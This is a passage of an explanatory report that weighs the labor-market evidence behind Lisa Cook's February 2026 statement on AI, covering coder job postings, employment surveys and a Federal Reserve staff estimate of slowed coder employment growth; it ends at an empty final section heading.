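# The labor-market evidence behind Lisa Cook's February 2026 statement that an AI transition has begun

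## What Cook said, and what kind of evidence it calls for

On 24 February 2026, Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said that artificial intelligence had begun to change the American labor market. Economists had debated the prospect since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write prose and computer code. As signs of the change, Cook named lower demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent college graduates, but she cited no study for either.

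The claim matters for interest rates as well as for job-seekers. Congress has given the Federal Reserve two goals, maximum employment and stable prices. When unemployment rises, the Fed usually cuts rates so that households and firms spend more. Cook warned that rate cuts might not fix unemployment that AI causes in a growing economy, because cheaper credit could raise prices without bringing the lost jobs back. Whether rate cuts would help unemployed graduates may therefore depend on whether AI or an ordinary slowdown in hiring is keeping them out of work.

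### The evidence paragraph

Cook (2026) delivered *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* on 24 February 2026, the last day of the annual policy conference of the National Association for Business Economics (NABE). The short text is mostly about innovation, productivity and monetary policy. One paragraph of five sentences covers the labor-market evidence.

In the first sentence, Cook says, "Evidence that the transition has commenced has emerged," although it is too soon to see the effects "in the aggregate", meaning in economy-wide figures such as the overall unemployment rate. "The transition" refers to the previous paragraph of the speech, where she wrote that the economy appears to be approaching the largest reorganization of work in generations. She wrote that old jobs may disappear before new ones arrive, so for a time unemployment may rise and labor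 force participation may fall.

Cook said that demand for labor has fallen in certain occupations, most of all for coders, and added that AI has made great progress in that field. Labor demand is the amount of labor that employers want at given wages. Economists can't observe it directly. Job postings and employment both provide some indirect evidence of it, but employment of coders could also fall because fewer people are offering to do the job.

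In the third sentence, Cook said that graduates' unemployment rate has risen over the last few years "at a time when some employers are deploying AI" on tasks that entry-level staff used to do. She described the two as happening at the same time, but did not say that AI caused the rise. The sentence on coders likewise reports a decline alongside progress in AI without saying that one caused the other. The causal suggestion comes from the opening sentence, which presents both facts as evidence of a transition that AI is driving.

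The last two sentences qualify this. Overall unemployment was still low at 4.3 percent and layoffs remained subdued, so, in Cook's words, "we do not yet know the exact evolution" of the transition or its intensity. The 4.3 percent was the January figure, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had published on 11 February. It was well below the average of 6.2 percent for the fifty years before the pandemic, a benchmark Cook had used earlier that month, but Gould (2026), in *January saw steady job growth*, noted that the rate had been 4.0 percent a year before. Subdued layoffs do not rule out an effect of AI, because employers can also shrink a group of workers by not replacing those who leave, which hurts people trying to get those jobs.

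None of the speech's eight footnotes is in the evidence paragraph. Two of them give sources for the statements that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940 and that people ask AI to settle marital disputes. The nearest note, the eighth, is in the preceding paragraph and refers to a speech Cook had given on 4 February.

A short talk doesn't need citations, and Cook may well have had particular research in mind. A week earlier, her colleague on the Board, Barr (2026), had footnoted several studies on the same subject in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* One of them used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of early-career workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen relative to that of experienced workers in the same jobs and of young workers in other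 jobs. Cook could have cited these studies, but we cannot tell whether she relied on them. Without a reference from her, we also cannot tell which occupations she meant by "coders", whether she was thinking of job advertisements or of people at work, or in which year her "last few years" began.

Some press coverage was less careful than Cook's wording. In Reuters' *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise*, Howard Schneider wrote that she had pointed to "the difficulties some workers face finding entry-level jobs". Her sentence mentions entry-level work only as the source of tasks that employers now give to AI, and its statistic is an unemployment rate. That rate can rise even if entry-level jobs are no harder to find. It rises when people without work take longer to find it (a lower job-finding rate), when more people lose their jobs (a higher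 separation rate), or when more people start to look. A 26-year-old laid off from a second job, for example, adds to unemployment among recent graduates, but not because of trouble finding entry-level work. Schneider also opened by writing that AI had triggered a generational shift in the labor market, whereas Cook had said that one appeared to be approaching. In Bloomberg's *Cook says Fed may not be able to counter AI-driven job loss*, Curran quoted her whole sentence on graduates, along with the next one, on low overall unemployment.

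### How the claim developed

Seven months earlier, Cook had treated job losses as a possibility and offered no data on employment. In *AI*, a speech to a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting on 17 July 2025, Cook (2025) said she expected AI to make workers more productive and to change the tasks within their jobs. She said that "a certain set of jobs may be replaced," as with many earlier breakthroughs, and that new kinds of work were already appearing.

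On 4 February 2026, in *Economic outlook*, Cook (2026) told the Economic Club of Miami that AI might destroy jobs before it created new ones, so unemployment could rise in between. This was still a forecast, and AI played almost no part in her description of the current labor market. Hiring had slowed, but she thought immigration policy and an aging population had reduced the supply of workers at about the same pace as demand had eased. In a passage about strain on poorer households, she noted that youth unemployment had risen since the previous spring and said that it tends to swing with the business cycle. This doesn't contradict her later remarks about recent college graduates, who are a different group from young people in general. But the cyclical explanation could apply to graduates too, and she did not discuss it on 24 February.

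Twenty days separate the Miami speech from the statement that the transition had commenced. The main new figures in that interval were mildly good: employers had added 130,000 jobs in January, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and the unemployment rate, at 4.3 percent, was a touch below December's 4.4. So the move from "may" to "has commenced" did not come from worse headline numbers. If something specific prompted it, Cook did not say what. (She gave a further update on AI and the economy in September 2026.)

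In the panel discussion after the speech, Curran reported, Cook said it may take five to ten years for AI's impact to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics. That means late 2027 at the earliest if counted from ChatGPT's release, or 2031 if counted from the speech. Effects on employment need not take as long to appear as effects on productivity, which is roughly output per hour of work. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve Board staff economists published a month after the speech, points out that a firm that expects AI to replace labor soon may freeze hiring before it has saved any labor.

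### How the government counts coders and graduates

Two monthly surveys supply most of the official evidence. The household survey (formally the Current Population Survey) collects information from about 60,000 eligible households on whether people worked, what work they do and whether they are looking for a job. The payroll survey (the Current Employment Statistics) collects employee counts from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. Both sample sizes come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* that was current when Cook spoke. The payroll survey counts jobs rather than people, so someone with two jobs appears twice in it but only once in the household survey. It also excludes self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated.

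The level of detail in each survey matters most for Cook's claim. The payroll survey breaks its counts down by industry but does not record a worker's occupation or degree. Monthly counts of coders or unemployed graduates have to come from the household survey, which is much noisier. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*, a monthly change in total employment must be about 600,000 to be statistically significant in the household survey, compared with 136,000 in the payroll survey. Estimates for a small group within the sample have a larger error relative to their size. A one-month jump of a percentage point or so in the graduate unemployment rate may therefore mean very little, so analysts usually average over many months.

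Both surveys have also been getting weaker. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit for Congress published in June, after the speech, found that response rates fell between 2015 and 2025 from 87 to 69 percent among households and from 62 to 42 percent among employers. In April 2025 the Bureau loosened its precision requirement for the national unemployment rate, so the household survey now has to be able to detect a monthly change of 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.2. The studies GAO reviewed found that nonresponse caused little bias in the unemployment rate, but none covered the years after 2021.

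The two surveys sometimes show different growth rates as well. Between March 2023 and March 2024, total employment grew by 0.3 percent in the household survey and 1.2 percent in the payroll survey. An analyst who only counted coders in the household survey over that year could have mistaken the survey's slower overall growth for weakness specific to coding jobs. To avoid this, Crane and Soto take the share of workers who are coders from the household survey and multiply it by the payroll survey's total.

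Occupation, the work a person does, is easy to confuse in this debate with industry, the business of the employer. A programmer at a bank, for example, has a coding occupation but works in the banking industry. By Crane and Soto's count, the industry that employs the most coders is computer systems design, which mostly does contract work for other firms. It employs about a third of the country's coders, but fewer than half of its workers are coders. It is also outside the "information" sector, which commentators often treat as the technology industry. Falling employment in the information sector is therefore weak evidence about coders.

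The choice of occupations also matters. "Coders" here means workers in occupations where programming is an important skill. Crane and Soto base this definition on O*NET, a Labor Department database that rates how much each skill matters in each occupation. Their group includes software developers, database administrators and several other occupations, and makes up about 3.7 percent of US employment. The official occupation "computer programmers" makes up only 0.3 percent, so even an accurate headline about programmers can describe less than a tenth of the people a reader would call coders.

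Job postings measure something different from any of these. A posting is an employer's announcement that it wants to hire, while employment is the number of people already in jobs. Postings react faster, but they can drop steeply while employment keeps rising, for instance when fewer people quit and leave positions to fill. In software development, postings on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, while the number of coders at work kept growing, though more slowly than before. "Demand has declined" is a fair summary of the postings, but it is true of employment only in the sense that growth has slowed.

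For graduates the measure is the unemployment rate, and its definition leaves room for surprises. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* gives the formula:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

A person counts as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for work at least once in the past four weeks, for example by sending an application. Reading job advertisements without answering them does not count as looking. People on temporary layoff do not have to look for work to be counted. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week is employed, so a graduate working a few café shifts is counted the same way as one in a career job.

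The unemployment rate for recent graduates, usually people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, can change even when nobody finds or loses a job, because so many people that age move between study and work. Suppose 900 graduates are in the labor force and 54 of them are unemployed, a rate of 6.0 percent. If 18 of the 54 give up looking and return to university, the rate falls to 36 out of 882, or 4.1 percent. If instead another 18 people leave university and start looking, it rises to 72 out of 918, or 7.8 percent. The Bureau's regular tables by education mostly start at age 25, so researchers generally calculate this rate from the survey's individual records.

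Another rule affects both of Cook's signs. The household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job and lists those who have never worked separately. A computer science graduate who has spent a year applying for programming jobs and has never held one is therefore not counted as an unemployed coder. If AI were keeping beginners out of coding jobs, the unemployment rate for coding occupations would not include those beginners. They would be counted among unemployed graduates, and only the subject of their degree would connect them to coding.

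### Before and after ChatGPT, and more and less exposed

To link any of these numbers to AI, researchers need a date for its arrival and a way to tell which jobs it reached.

Most studies use November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as the dividing date. Crane and Soto call it the most natural choice, since it is probably when most managers first noticed what the technology might do, but they acknowledge that it is imprecise. GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, was already on the market, and later models write far better code than the first ChatGPT did. Other changes around that time also hurt companies that employ programmers. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, consumers were shifting their spending away from online services as the pandemic eased, and a change in tax law made software development more expensive for many firms. A break in the data at the end of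 2022 is therefore consistent with an effect of AI, but equally consistent with several other explanations.

The second tool is an AI exposure score, which ranks occupations by how much of their work AI can do or is doing. Comparing highly exposed jobs with the rest over the same months filters out anything that affected all jobs equally. Some scores are based on judgments of what AI can do. For the best known of these, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked people and the language model GPT-4 which work activities a language model could speed up. Other scores are based on observed use, such as data from the AI company Anthropic, which matches conversations with its chatbot Claude to the most similar O*NET tasks and publishes the totals.

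Crane and Soto compared the two scores by taking the most exposed jobs on each, about a fifth of employment, and checking how much the groups overlapped.

| Share of US private employment (percent) | High judged capability | Lower judged capability |
|---|---|---|
| High observed use | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| Lower observed use | 9.9 | 71.2 |

About half of the employment that ranks high on one score does not rank high on the other. Both scores have known weaknesses. GPT-4 was trained on text that ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its training data contained little evidence of what such systems could do. The Claude data come from individual users and exclude business customers. Claude also seems to attract programmers. Computer and mathematical occupations account for more than a third of its queries but 3.4 percent of the workforce, and only 4.2 percent of ChatGPT prompts concern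 programming. Crane and Soto suggest that the judged score may better identify jobs that AI will eventually reach, while the usage score may better identify jobs it has already reached.

The disagreement between the scores hardly matters for coders, because more than 98 percent of their employment falls in the top group on either one. (Coders were chosen partly because of the Claude data, so the match with the judged score is the more informative of the two.) The disagreement matters much more for graduates, who work in all sorts of occupations. A study of whether young people in exposed jobs have fared worse may cover rather different people depending on the score it uses. That makes the second of Cook's signs harder to attribute to AI than the first.

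Cook's paragraph raises three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether each change happened, which researchers can check with job postings, employment counts and unemployment rates, provided the groups and dates stay fixed. The second is whether AI caused it. Answering that requires an estimate of how many coders and graduates would have been in work without language models, and every such estimate depends on assumptions about interest rates, the pandemic and other factors. The third is whether the effect should show in aggregate data by now. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, another Board staff paper, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), still described the labor-market effects as "small and somewhat mixed", with most of its analysis finished in June 2026. That could mean that AI has had little effect so far, or that it has had a large effect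 on groups too small to move a national average.

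## Did demand for coders decline? Job postings and employment counts

Whether demand for coders "has declined" depends on the starting date and on whether one measures job postings or employment. In early 2026 employers were advertising far fewer software jobs than in early 2022, but about as many as in early 2025. More coders were employed than in 2022, though their number had been growing slowly. Cook did not say which comparison she meant.

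### The Indeed index

The most familiar evidence on demand is an index of software-development advertisements on the job site Indeed. The index is set to 100 on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic, so a reading of 70 means 30 percent fewer advertisements than on that day. Indeed adjusts for seasonal swings, which it estimates from 2017 to 2019 data. Figures in older articles may differ from the current series because Indeed changed its method in December 2022 and recalculated the whole history. This change is described in the notes to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a page in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database.

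| Date | Index (1 February 2020 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Late February 2022 (peak) | more than 200 |
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 |
| 5 December 2025 | 67.4 |
| 23 January 2026 | 68.2 |
| 24 February 2026 (Cook's speech) | 70.9 |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 |
| June 2026 | about 73 |

The peak comes from the FRED Blog's *Was there a tech-hiring bubble?* The other readings come from versions of the series that FRED or Indeed published at different times, so differences of about a point may be due to revisions.

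Most of the fall in postings happened in 2022 and 2023, and it began before ChatGPT's release. On 31 October 2022, a month before the release, Fortune (2022) reported that postings for software developers had dropped nearly 30 percent since the previous December, more than for any other profession. By 7 July 2023 they were 60 percent lower than a year earlier and below their pre-pandemic level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2023), the research arm of the job site Indeed. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025), which covered a wider group of technology and mathematics jobs, found that nearly half of the net decline between the 2022 peak and July 2025 came before ChatGPT's release. Much of the rest came in the first half of 2023, when few employers were using generative AI.

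That timing rules out AI as the trigger, but AI could still be holding postings down, a possibility Indeed's economists raised themselves. A partial recovery might have been expected after the pandemic hiring boom unwound, but for a long time none came. The economists also found that, across most large cities, technology hiring was weakest where other hiring was weak too, which points to the wider economy. Between early 2020 and early 2025, technology postings fell 28 percent in Austin, where other postings rose 11 percent, and 51 percent in Boston, where other postings fell 8 percent.

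The index then hardly moved. In February 2025, *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), an article in the programmers' newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, put developer listings about 35 percent below their February 2020 level and listings for all jobs 10 percent above theirs. Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) reports that software postings rose by 0.8 percent in the year to 23 January 2026, while postings of all kinds fell by 5.9 percent. Judging by postings, demand for developers held up better than demand for the average worker in the twelve months before Cook's speech.

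Over the same year, postings did worse in related fields than in software development, falling 10 percent in data and analytics and 13 to 14 percent in the two categories that cover IT support, infrastructure and systems. Crane and Soto count some of these workers as coders, since their definition includes database and network administrators. Anyone arguing that demand was still falling when Cook spoke would have to rely on these categories rather than on software development.

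The index combines different kinds of work, which can be separated by job title. Of 149 technology titles with at least 1,000 postings in early 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab found only 28 above their pre-pandemic level. Postings for software engineers, the most common title, were down 49 percent, and those for web developers and for specialists in Java or iPhone software were down more than 60 percent. Postings for machine learning engineers, who build AI systems, were 59 percent above their early 2020 level, although they too had fallen by almost half since 2022.

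### The partial recovery of 2026

After the speech, software postings kept rising slowly. By June 2026 they were still about 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. But Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) calculated that they had grown almost 15 percent since late February 2025, while overall postings fell 7 percent. It chose that starting point because Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits programs with little supervision, at that time.

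The size of the rise depends a good deal on the starting date. A 15 percent rise to about 72.5 implies that the index was near 63 on 24 February 2025. On FRED it was 66 seventeen days earlier, and the rise from there is about 10 percent. The index recovered from either date, but the larger figure starts from a low point.

Senior positions accounted for 71 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, so beginners benefited much less from the recovery than the total suggests. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent (the two groups overlap). Indeed's economists also found that from May 2022 to May 2026, postings tended to fall more in occupations that were more exposed to AI. In the last of those four years, however, the most exposed occupations generally recovered the most. The economists suggest that AI may be shifting from destroying jobs to creating them. But these are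 only correlations, and the occupations whose postings had fallen the most also had the most room to recover, with or without AI.

The gap with other jobs remained wide. In June the overall index stood at 101, against about 73 for software, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The writer Dror Poleg still described software hiring demand as substantially weaker than the rest of the market on his dashboard *Software development job postings vs. all jobs*, which plots both Indeed series with data to 14 August.

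By November there were signs that the recovery was stalling, at least among technology companies. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, used a count of openings at more than 9,000 such companies worldwide. Open engineering roles had grown by 29 percent through 2024 and 15 percent through 2025, but by only 2.5 percent over the past year, and were below their March level. This count had risen strongly while Indeed's was flat, probably because the two cover different employers. Indeed's index includes American banks, hospitals and contractors as well as technology firms, and excludes jobs abroad.

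### What advertisements leave out

An index of postings differs from a count of vacancies in several ways. A company that fills a job through a referral or an internal promotion may never advertise it. One advertisement can cover one job or twenty. And if employers move their advertising from Indeed to a competitor, Indeed's index falls even though hiring has not changed. That last problem is minor over a few weeks but could be serious in a comparison with February 2020. Comparing software postings with all postings on Indeed helps if the site has lost customers generally, since both would fall, but not if technology firms in particular have left.

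Records of actual hires avoid these problems but have others. Rachitsky also reported figures from Live Data Technologies, a firm that tracks the job changes of 124 million professionals. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. The number fell every year in between. Since January 2024, worldwide openings have risen by 44 percent while American hires have fallen by 17 percent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. That may be true, but companies may also be opening more of these jobs in other countries, so the rise in postings shouldn't be read as a rise in US hiring.

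Wage growth is another possible sign of demand. In May 2023, advertised wages for software jobs were growing by 1.7 percent a year, compared with 5.3 percent across the labor market. By December 2025, software wage growth had risen to 2.1 percent, which Indeed Hiring Lab describes as right on pace with the overall market. The gap closed mostly because wage growth in other jobs had slowed.

### Programmers and developers

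Official statistics separate two occupations that most people would treat as one. "Computer programmers", who write, modify and test code, numbered 121,200 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*. There were fourteen times as many "software developers" that year, 1,693,800, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. That number had barely changed from 1,692,100 in 2023, the figure in a Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) article on AI and its projections. Indeed Hiring Lab noted that in the Bureau's 2024 employer survey, employment fell for programmers and web developers, rose for data scientists, and was roughly stable for software developers.

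Part of the decline in programmer jobs reflects work moving to other job titles. The Labor Department, as quoted in Vault's careers guide *Industry Outlook*, gives two reasons for the decline: companies are automating repetitive programming, partly with AI, and developers and other staff are taking over some of the more demanding work. Only the first reduces the amount of coding work for people. If a bank replaces a programmer with a developer who maintains the same system, official statistics record one fewer programmer and one more developer.

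Crane and Soto looked at how developers describe their own duties and concluded that they are hands-on coders. They checked because O*NET's task list emphasizes designing software and meeting clients, which gives the impression that developers do not really code. They also cite a March 2025 Washington Post article about lost programming jobs to show why it is important to count developers as well. Both occupations matter because programmers are a minority of coders, and looking only at developers would hide whatever is happening to routine programming.

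Programmer counts from different sources also can't be compared directly. By Crane and Soto's figures, programmers made up 0.288 percent of employment in the household survey in 2022, or some 455,000 of the roughly 158 million people at work. The Bureau's figure for 2024 is 121,200, but this does not mean the occupation lost three-quarters of its workers in two years. The household survey relies on people's descriptions of their own jobs, while the 2024 figure comes mainly from employers, who probably class many of the same people as developers or analysts.

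The household survey shows slower employment growth for coders as a whole, rather than a decline. Employment in computer and mathematical occupations, a somewhat wider group that includes IT support, fell 2 percent in 2024. It was still 19 percent higher than in 2019, while total employment had grown 2.4 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Using data through January 2026, Crane and Soto estimate that coder employment growth slowed from nearly 5 percent a year before ChatGPT to about 1 percent after it.

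The Bureau also projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead and updates the projections every year. When Cook spoke, the latest projections covered 2024 to 2034. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) replaced them on 27 August 2026.

| Projection period | Computer programmers | Software developers | Developer jobs added over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | −10% | +17.9% | 303,700 |
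| 2024–34 | −6% | +15.8% | 267,700 |
| 2025–35 | −7.3% | about +10% | about 175,000 |

The middle figures for developers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*. The 10 percent in the last row is the Bureau's projection for developers, quality assurance analysts and testers combined, so it is not strictly comparable with the percentages above it. The number of jobs added is for developers alone and comes from *Software Developers*, a page on the wage-data site Wagedex that reproduces the Bureau's tables and gives an average gain of 17,470 a year. Wagedex is also the source for the latest programmer figure.

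Under the latest projection, developers gain about a third fewer jobs than under the one in force in February 2026. That is a large revision for one year, though the Bureau still calls the growth "much faster than the average". The projections can't show how demand had already changed by the time of the speech, because they are judgments about a decade and the Bureau can lower them because it expects weaker demand in future.

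### How openings can halve while employment grows

Openings and employment can move in opposite directions because employers advertise mainly to replace people who leave. If hires and departures both fall, employment can keep rising as long as hires exceed departures.

Imagine an economy with 1,000 coders, where employers post one advertisement for every person they hire.

| | Boom year | Slow year |
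|---|---|---|
| Coders at the start | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Coders who leave their employer | 150 | 90 |
| – for another coding job | 100 | 50 |
| – for other work, retirement or unemployment | 50 | 40 |
| Hires (and advertisements) | 200 | 100 |
| – from another coding job | 100 | 50 |
| – from outside coding | 100 | 50 |
| Coders at the end | 1,050 | 1,060 |

Advertisements fall by half, yet employment rises by ten. Employment growth slows from 5 percent to about 1 percent, close to the slowdown that Crane and Soto estimate. Advertisements fall mainly because fewer coders switch employers, and each switch creates a vacancy at the old firm. If 150 people had left in the slow year too, employment would have dropped back to 1,000.

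The numbers are invented, but most real openings also come from replacement. According to Wagedex, about 82 percent of the 95,300 openings a year that the Bureau projects for developers replace people who change occupation or leave the labor force. Coders who move between employers would add more vacancies. If hires of software engineers have fallen by more than half since 2022, as Rachitsky's data indicate, while the number of developers held steady or grew, departures must have fallen sharply too.

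People trying to enter the occupation fare much worse than the employment total suggests. In the example, places for newcomers drop from 100 to 50 in a year when the occupation grows. Indeed Hiring Lab similarly said that in 2025 the hiring freeze had hurt technology job-seekers more than people already in technology jobs. It also doubted that such a wide gap could last long. If postings do not recover and people start leaving at normal rates again, employment will shrink.

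### Which version of the claim holds

The safest version of Cook's statement is that employers had far fewer openings for coders in February 2026 than in 2022. The choice of 2022, the peak of an extraordinary boom, does not explain the whole decline, because software postings were also about 30 percent lower than before the pandemic, while postings for all jobs were slightly higher. There is also good evidence that coders' employment grew more slowly, although that is a weaker claim than many readers would take from the word "declined".

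There were fewer jobs in the official occupation of computer programmers, but not for coders as a group. By Indeed's figures, demand for software developers was no longer falling when Cook spoke. Most of the drop in postings had happened more than two years earlier, and postings had begun to rise slightly.

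## The Federal Reserve staff estimate of AI's effect on coder employment

Coder employment has grown much more slowly since ChatGPT's release, but AI is only one possible reason. In their March 2026 paper, Crane and Soto tried to separate changes specific to coders from changes across the industries that employ them. They estimate that factors specific to coders have slowed coder employment growth by about 3 percentage points a year.

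The Board posted the paper after Cook's speech and attributes the views in it to Crane and Soto, not to itself or other staff.

Crane and Soto chose coders because programming is one of the main uses of generative AI, so any effect on employment should appear there first. In theory, AI could either reduce or increase coder employment. Suppose an AI assistant lets each coder produce 25 percent more. If customers then buy 10 percent more software, employers need 12 percent fewer coders (1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88). If customers buy 40 percent more, employers need 12 percent more coders (1.40 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12). Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to grow faster than productivity in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products.

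### Choosing the occupations

O*NET's ratings of how important programming is in each occupation run from 1 to 5, and computer programmers score 4.75. Crane and Soto classify the ten occupations that score above 2.76 as coders. Together, these occupations make up 3.7 percent of employment.

Software developers are the largest occupation in this group, but O*NET has no programming score for them. A statistical model predicted a score of 2.28 from O*NET's task descriptions, too low to include them. Crane and Soto concluded that developers are hands-on coders and assigned them a 4 instead.

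A small change in the cut-off would also have changed the group of coders substantially. "Computer scientists and web developers", who make up a third of all coders, score 2.78, so a cut-off of 2.79 would have excluded them. Managers of computer and information systems score 2.75, so a cut-off of 2.74 would have added them.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology after the paper appeared, objects that this definition covers far more than coding. That is a fair criticism, since the definition includes physicists and statistical assistants, although these are small occupations. The essay also argues that the method misses self-employment, so some of the apparent slowdown could be coders starting their own businesses. This objection is weaker, because the household survey, which supplies the coder share, includes the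 self-employed. A coder who goes freelance still counts as a coder unless the new business changes her occupation, for example to manager.

### The trend before and after ChatGPT

The first calculation fits one straight line to the logarithm of coder employment before November 2022 and another from that month on. In a logarithmic series the slope of the line is the growth rate. The equation is:

ln(coders) = α + β₁ × After + β₂ × time + β₃ × (After × time) + error

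"After" is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₁ measures any one-time jump in the level, β₂ is the growth rate before ChatGPT's release, and β₃ is the change in the growth rate afterwards. The data cover 133 months up to January 2026, with an interpolated figure for October 2025, when there was no household survey.

β₂ comes out at 4.9 percent a year and β₃ at −3.9 points. The result hardly changes when Crane and Soto drop the worst of the pandemic (January 2020 to June 2021). If they leave out 2022 and 2023 instead, to allow for doubt about when AI arrived, the slowdown is 3.3 points.

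Anything else that changed around the end of 2022 would affect β₃ just as AI would.

### Separating coders from their industries

One obvious alternative is that the industries where coders work ran into trouble, and coders suffered along with their colleagues. To allow for this, Crane and Soto split the growth of coder employment into two parts:

growth of coder employment = Σ sᵢ(cᵢ − gᵢ) + Σ sᵢgᵢ

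Here sᵢ is the share of all coders who work in industry i at the start of the period, cᵢ is the growth of coder jobs in that industry, and gᵢ is the growth of all jobs in it. The right-hand sum, the between-industry part, is the growth in coder jobs that would have occurred if the proportion of coders in each industry's workforce had stayed constant. The sum before it is the within-industry part, which is negative when coders become a smaller proportion of the workforce within industries.

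In this invented example, 60 percent of coders work in industry A and 40 percent in industry B.

| | Industry A | Industry B | All coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of coders | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Growth of all jobs | +2% | −1% | |
| Growth of coder jobs | −1% | −4% | −2.2% |
| Between-industry part | 0.6 × 2 = +1.2 | 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Within-industry part | 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8 | 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2 | −3.0 |

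Coder employment fell by 2.2 percent. Based only on the industries coders work in, it should have grown by 0.8 percent, so those industries don't explain the decline. In both industries, coder jobs grew 3 percentage points less than jobs overall.

The formula is true by definition, so drawing causal conclusions from it requires an assumption that an industry without a coder-specific shock would expand or shrink all its occupations in proportion. Crane and Soto consider this a reasonable approximation but do not formally test it. They build a counterfactual by chaining the monthly between-industry parts into an index set equal to actual coder employment in November 2022. They exclude coders when measuring each industry's growth, because a fall in coder jobs would otherwise lower the counterfactual too. They then run the same regression on the gap between actual employment and the counterfactual.

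They also tried the method on older cases, using census data from 1980 to 2012. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, but the number of tellers stayed roughly flat because banks opened more branches. With the method, they found a large negative shock to tellers within a growing industry. Sewing machine operators lost their jobs as trade shrank the whole domestic textile industry, and they attributed most of the decline in operators' employment to the industry.

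Data entry keyers are a harder precedent to interpret. The method finds a negative shock to them from the 1990s, which Crane and Soto think may have come from the internet and offshoring. A negative within-industry part therefore means only that employers are using relatively fewer workers in an occupation, and the reason could be software, offshoring or a change in tax law. The tellers also show that a technology can reduce an occupation's share of an industry while helping that industry grow, but the method counts only the reduction.

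### The size of the slowdown

| | Growth before ChatGPT (% a year) | Change after (points) | Growth after (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders, all industries | 4.9 | −3.9 | 1.0 |
| Coders in coder-intensive industries | 6.1 | −6.2 | −0.1 |
| Coders in other industries | 3.9 | −2.0 | 1.9 |
| Coders relative to their industries, all | −1.0 | −3.2 | −4.2 |
| Coders relative to their industries, coder-intensive | −2.4 | −3.6 | −5.9 |
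| Coders relative to their industries, other | +0.6 | −3.0 | −2.4 |
| Least AI-exposed jobs relative to their industries | −3.9 | +0.3 | −3.6 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. Coder-intensive industries are those where coders make up more than a tenth of the workforce. Every change in the table is statistically significant except the one for the least exposed jobs.

The main estimate, a 3.2-point slowdown relative to industry growth, has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, which doesn't account for possible flaws in the method. The comparison group is the least exposed jobs, the fifth of employment with the lowest observed use of Claude. If the reopening of the economy after the pandemic had disrupted occupations generally, their employment trend should have changed too. It did not in the baseline estimate, though it slows by about 1 point when Crane and Soto leave out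 2022 and 2023. Also, these workers had no technology boom to recover from, so the comparison can't rule out a shock that hit technology workers for reasons other than AI.

The headline of The Decoder's article, *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*, understates the slowdown, since growth fell by about four-fifths, from 4.9 to 1.0 percent. The article also describes programmer employment as "still falling" by about three percentage points a year after the adjustment for industries, but the number of coders rose, and the three points are a reduction in its growth rate. It places the sharpest slowdown in contract software firms, yet Crane and Soto's estimate for coder-intensive industries rises from 3.6 to 9.1 points when they leave those firms out.

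### Half a million missing jobs

To give a sense of scale, Crane and Soto convert the estimate into jobs. They start from 5.735 million coders in November 2022 and take off 3 percent a year for three years:

5.735 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 500,000

About half a million more people would have been working as coders without the shock. This figure is at least as uncertain as the growth estimate behind it. The same calculation gives about 380,000 with the 2.2-point slowdown that Crane and Soto find when they include coders in each industry's growth, and about 730,000 with the 4.4-point slowdown they find when they omit 2022 and 2023.

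Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Most of the people who would have become coders took up other occupations, so they are unlikely to be unemployed. Some of these occupations may suit them well, especially if AI is moving programming work into management and other fields. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that AI creates elsewhere by making the economy more productive. Crane and Soto do consider the coders employed by AI developers, an offset they put at less than 2 percent of the total even on generous assumptions.

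The Federal Reserve staff point out that a similarly crude conversion of the Stanford payroll study gives about 475,000 jobs. This match supports their estimate less than it appears to, because the Stanford figure covers workers aged 22 to 25 in all kinds of exposed occupations, while the staff figure covers coders of every age.

### How well the estimate holds up

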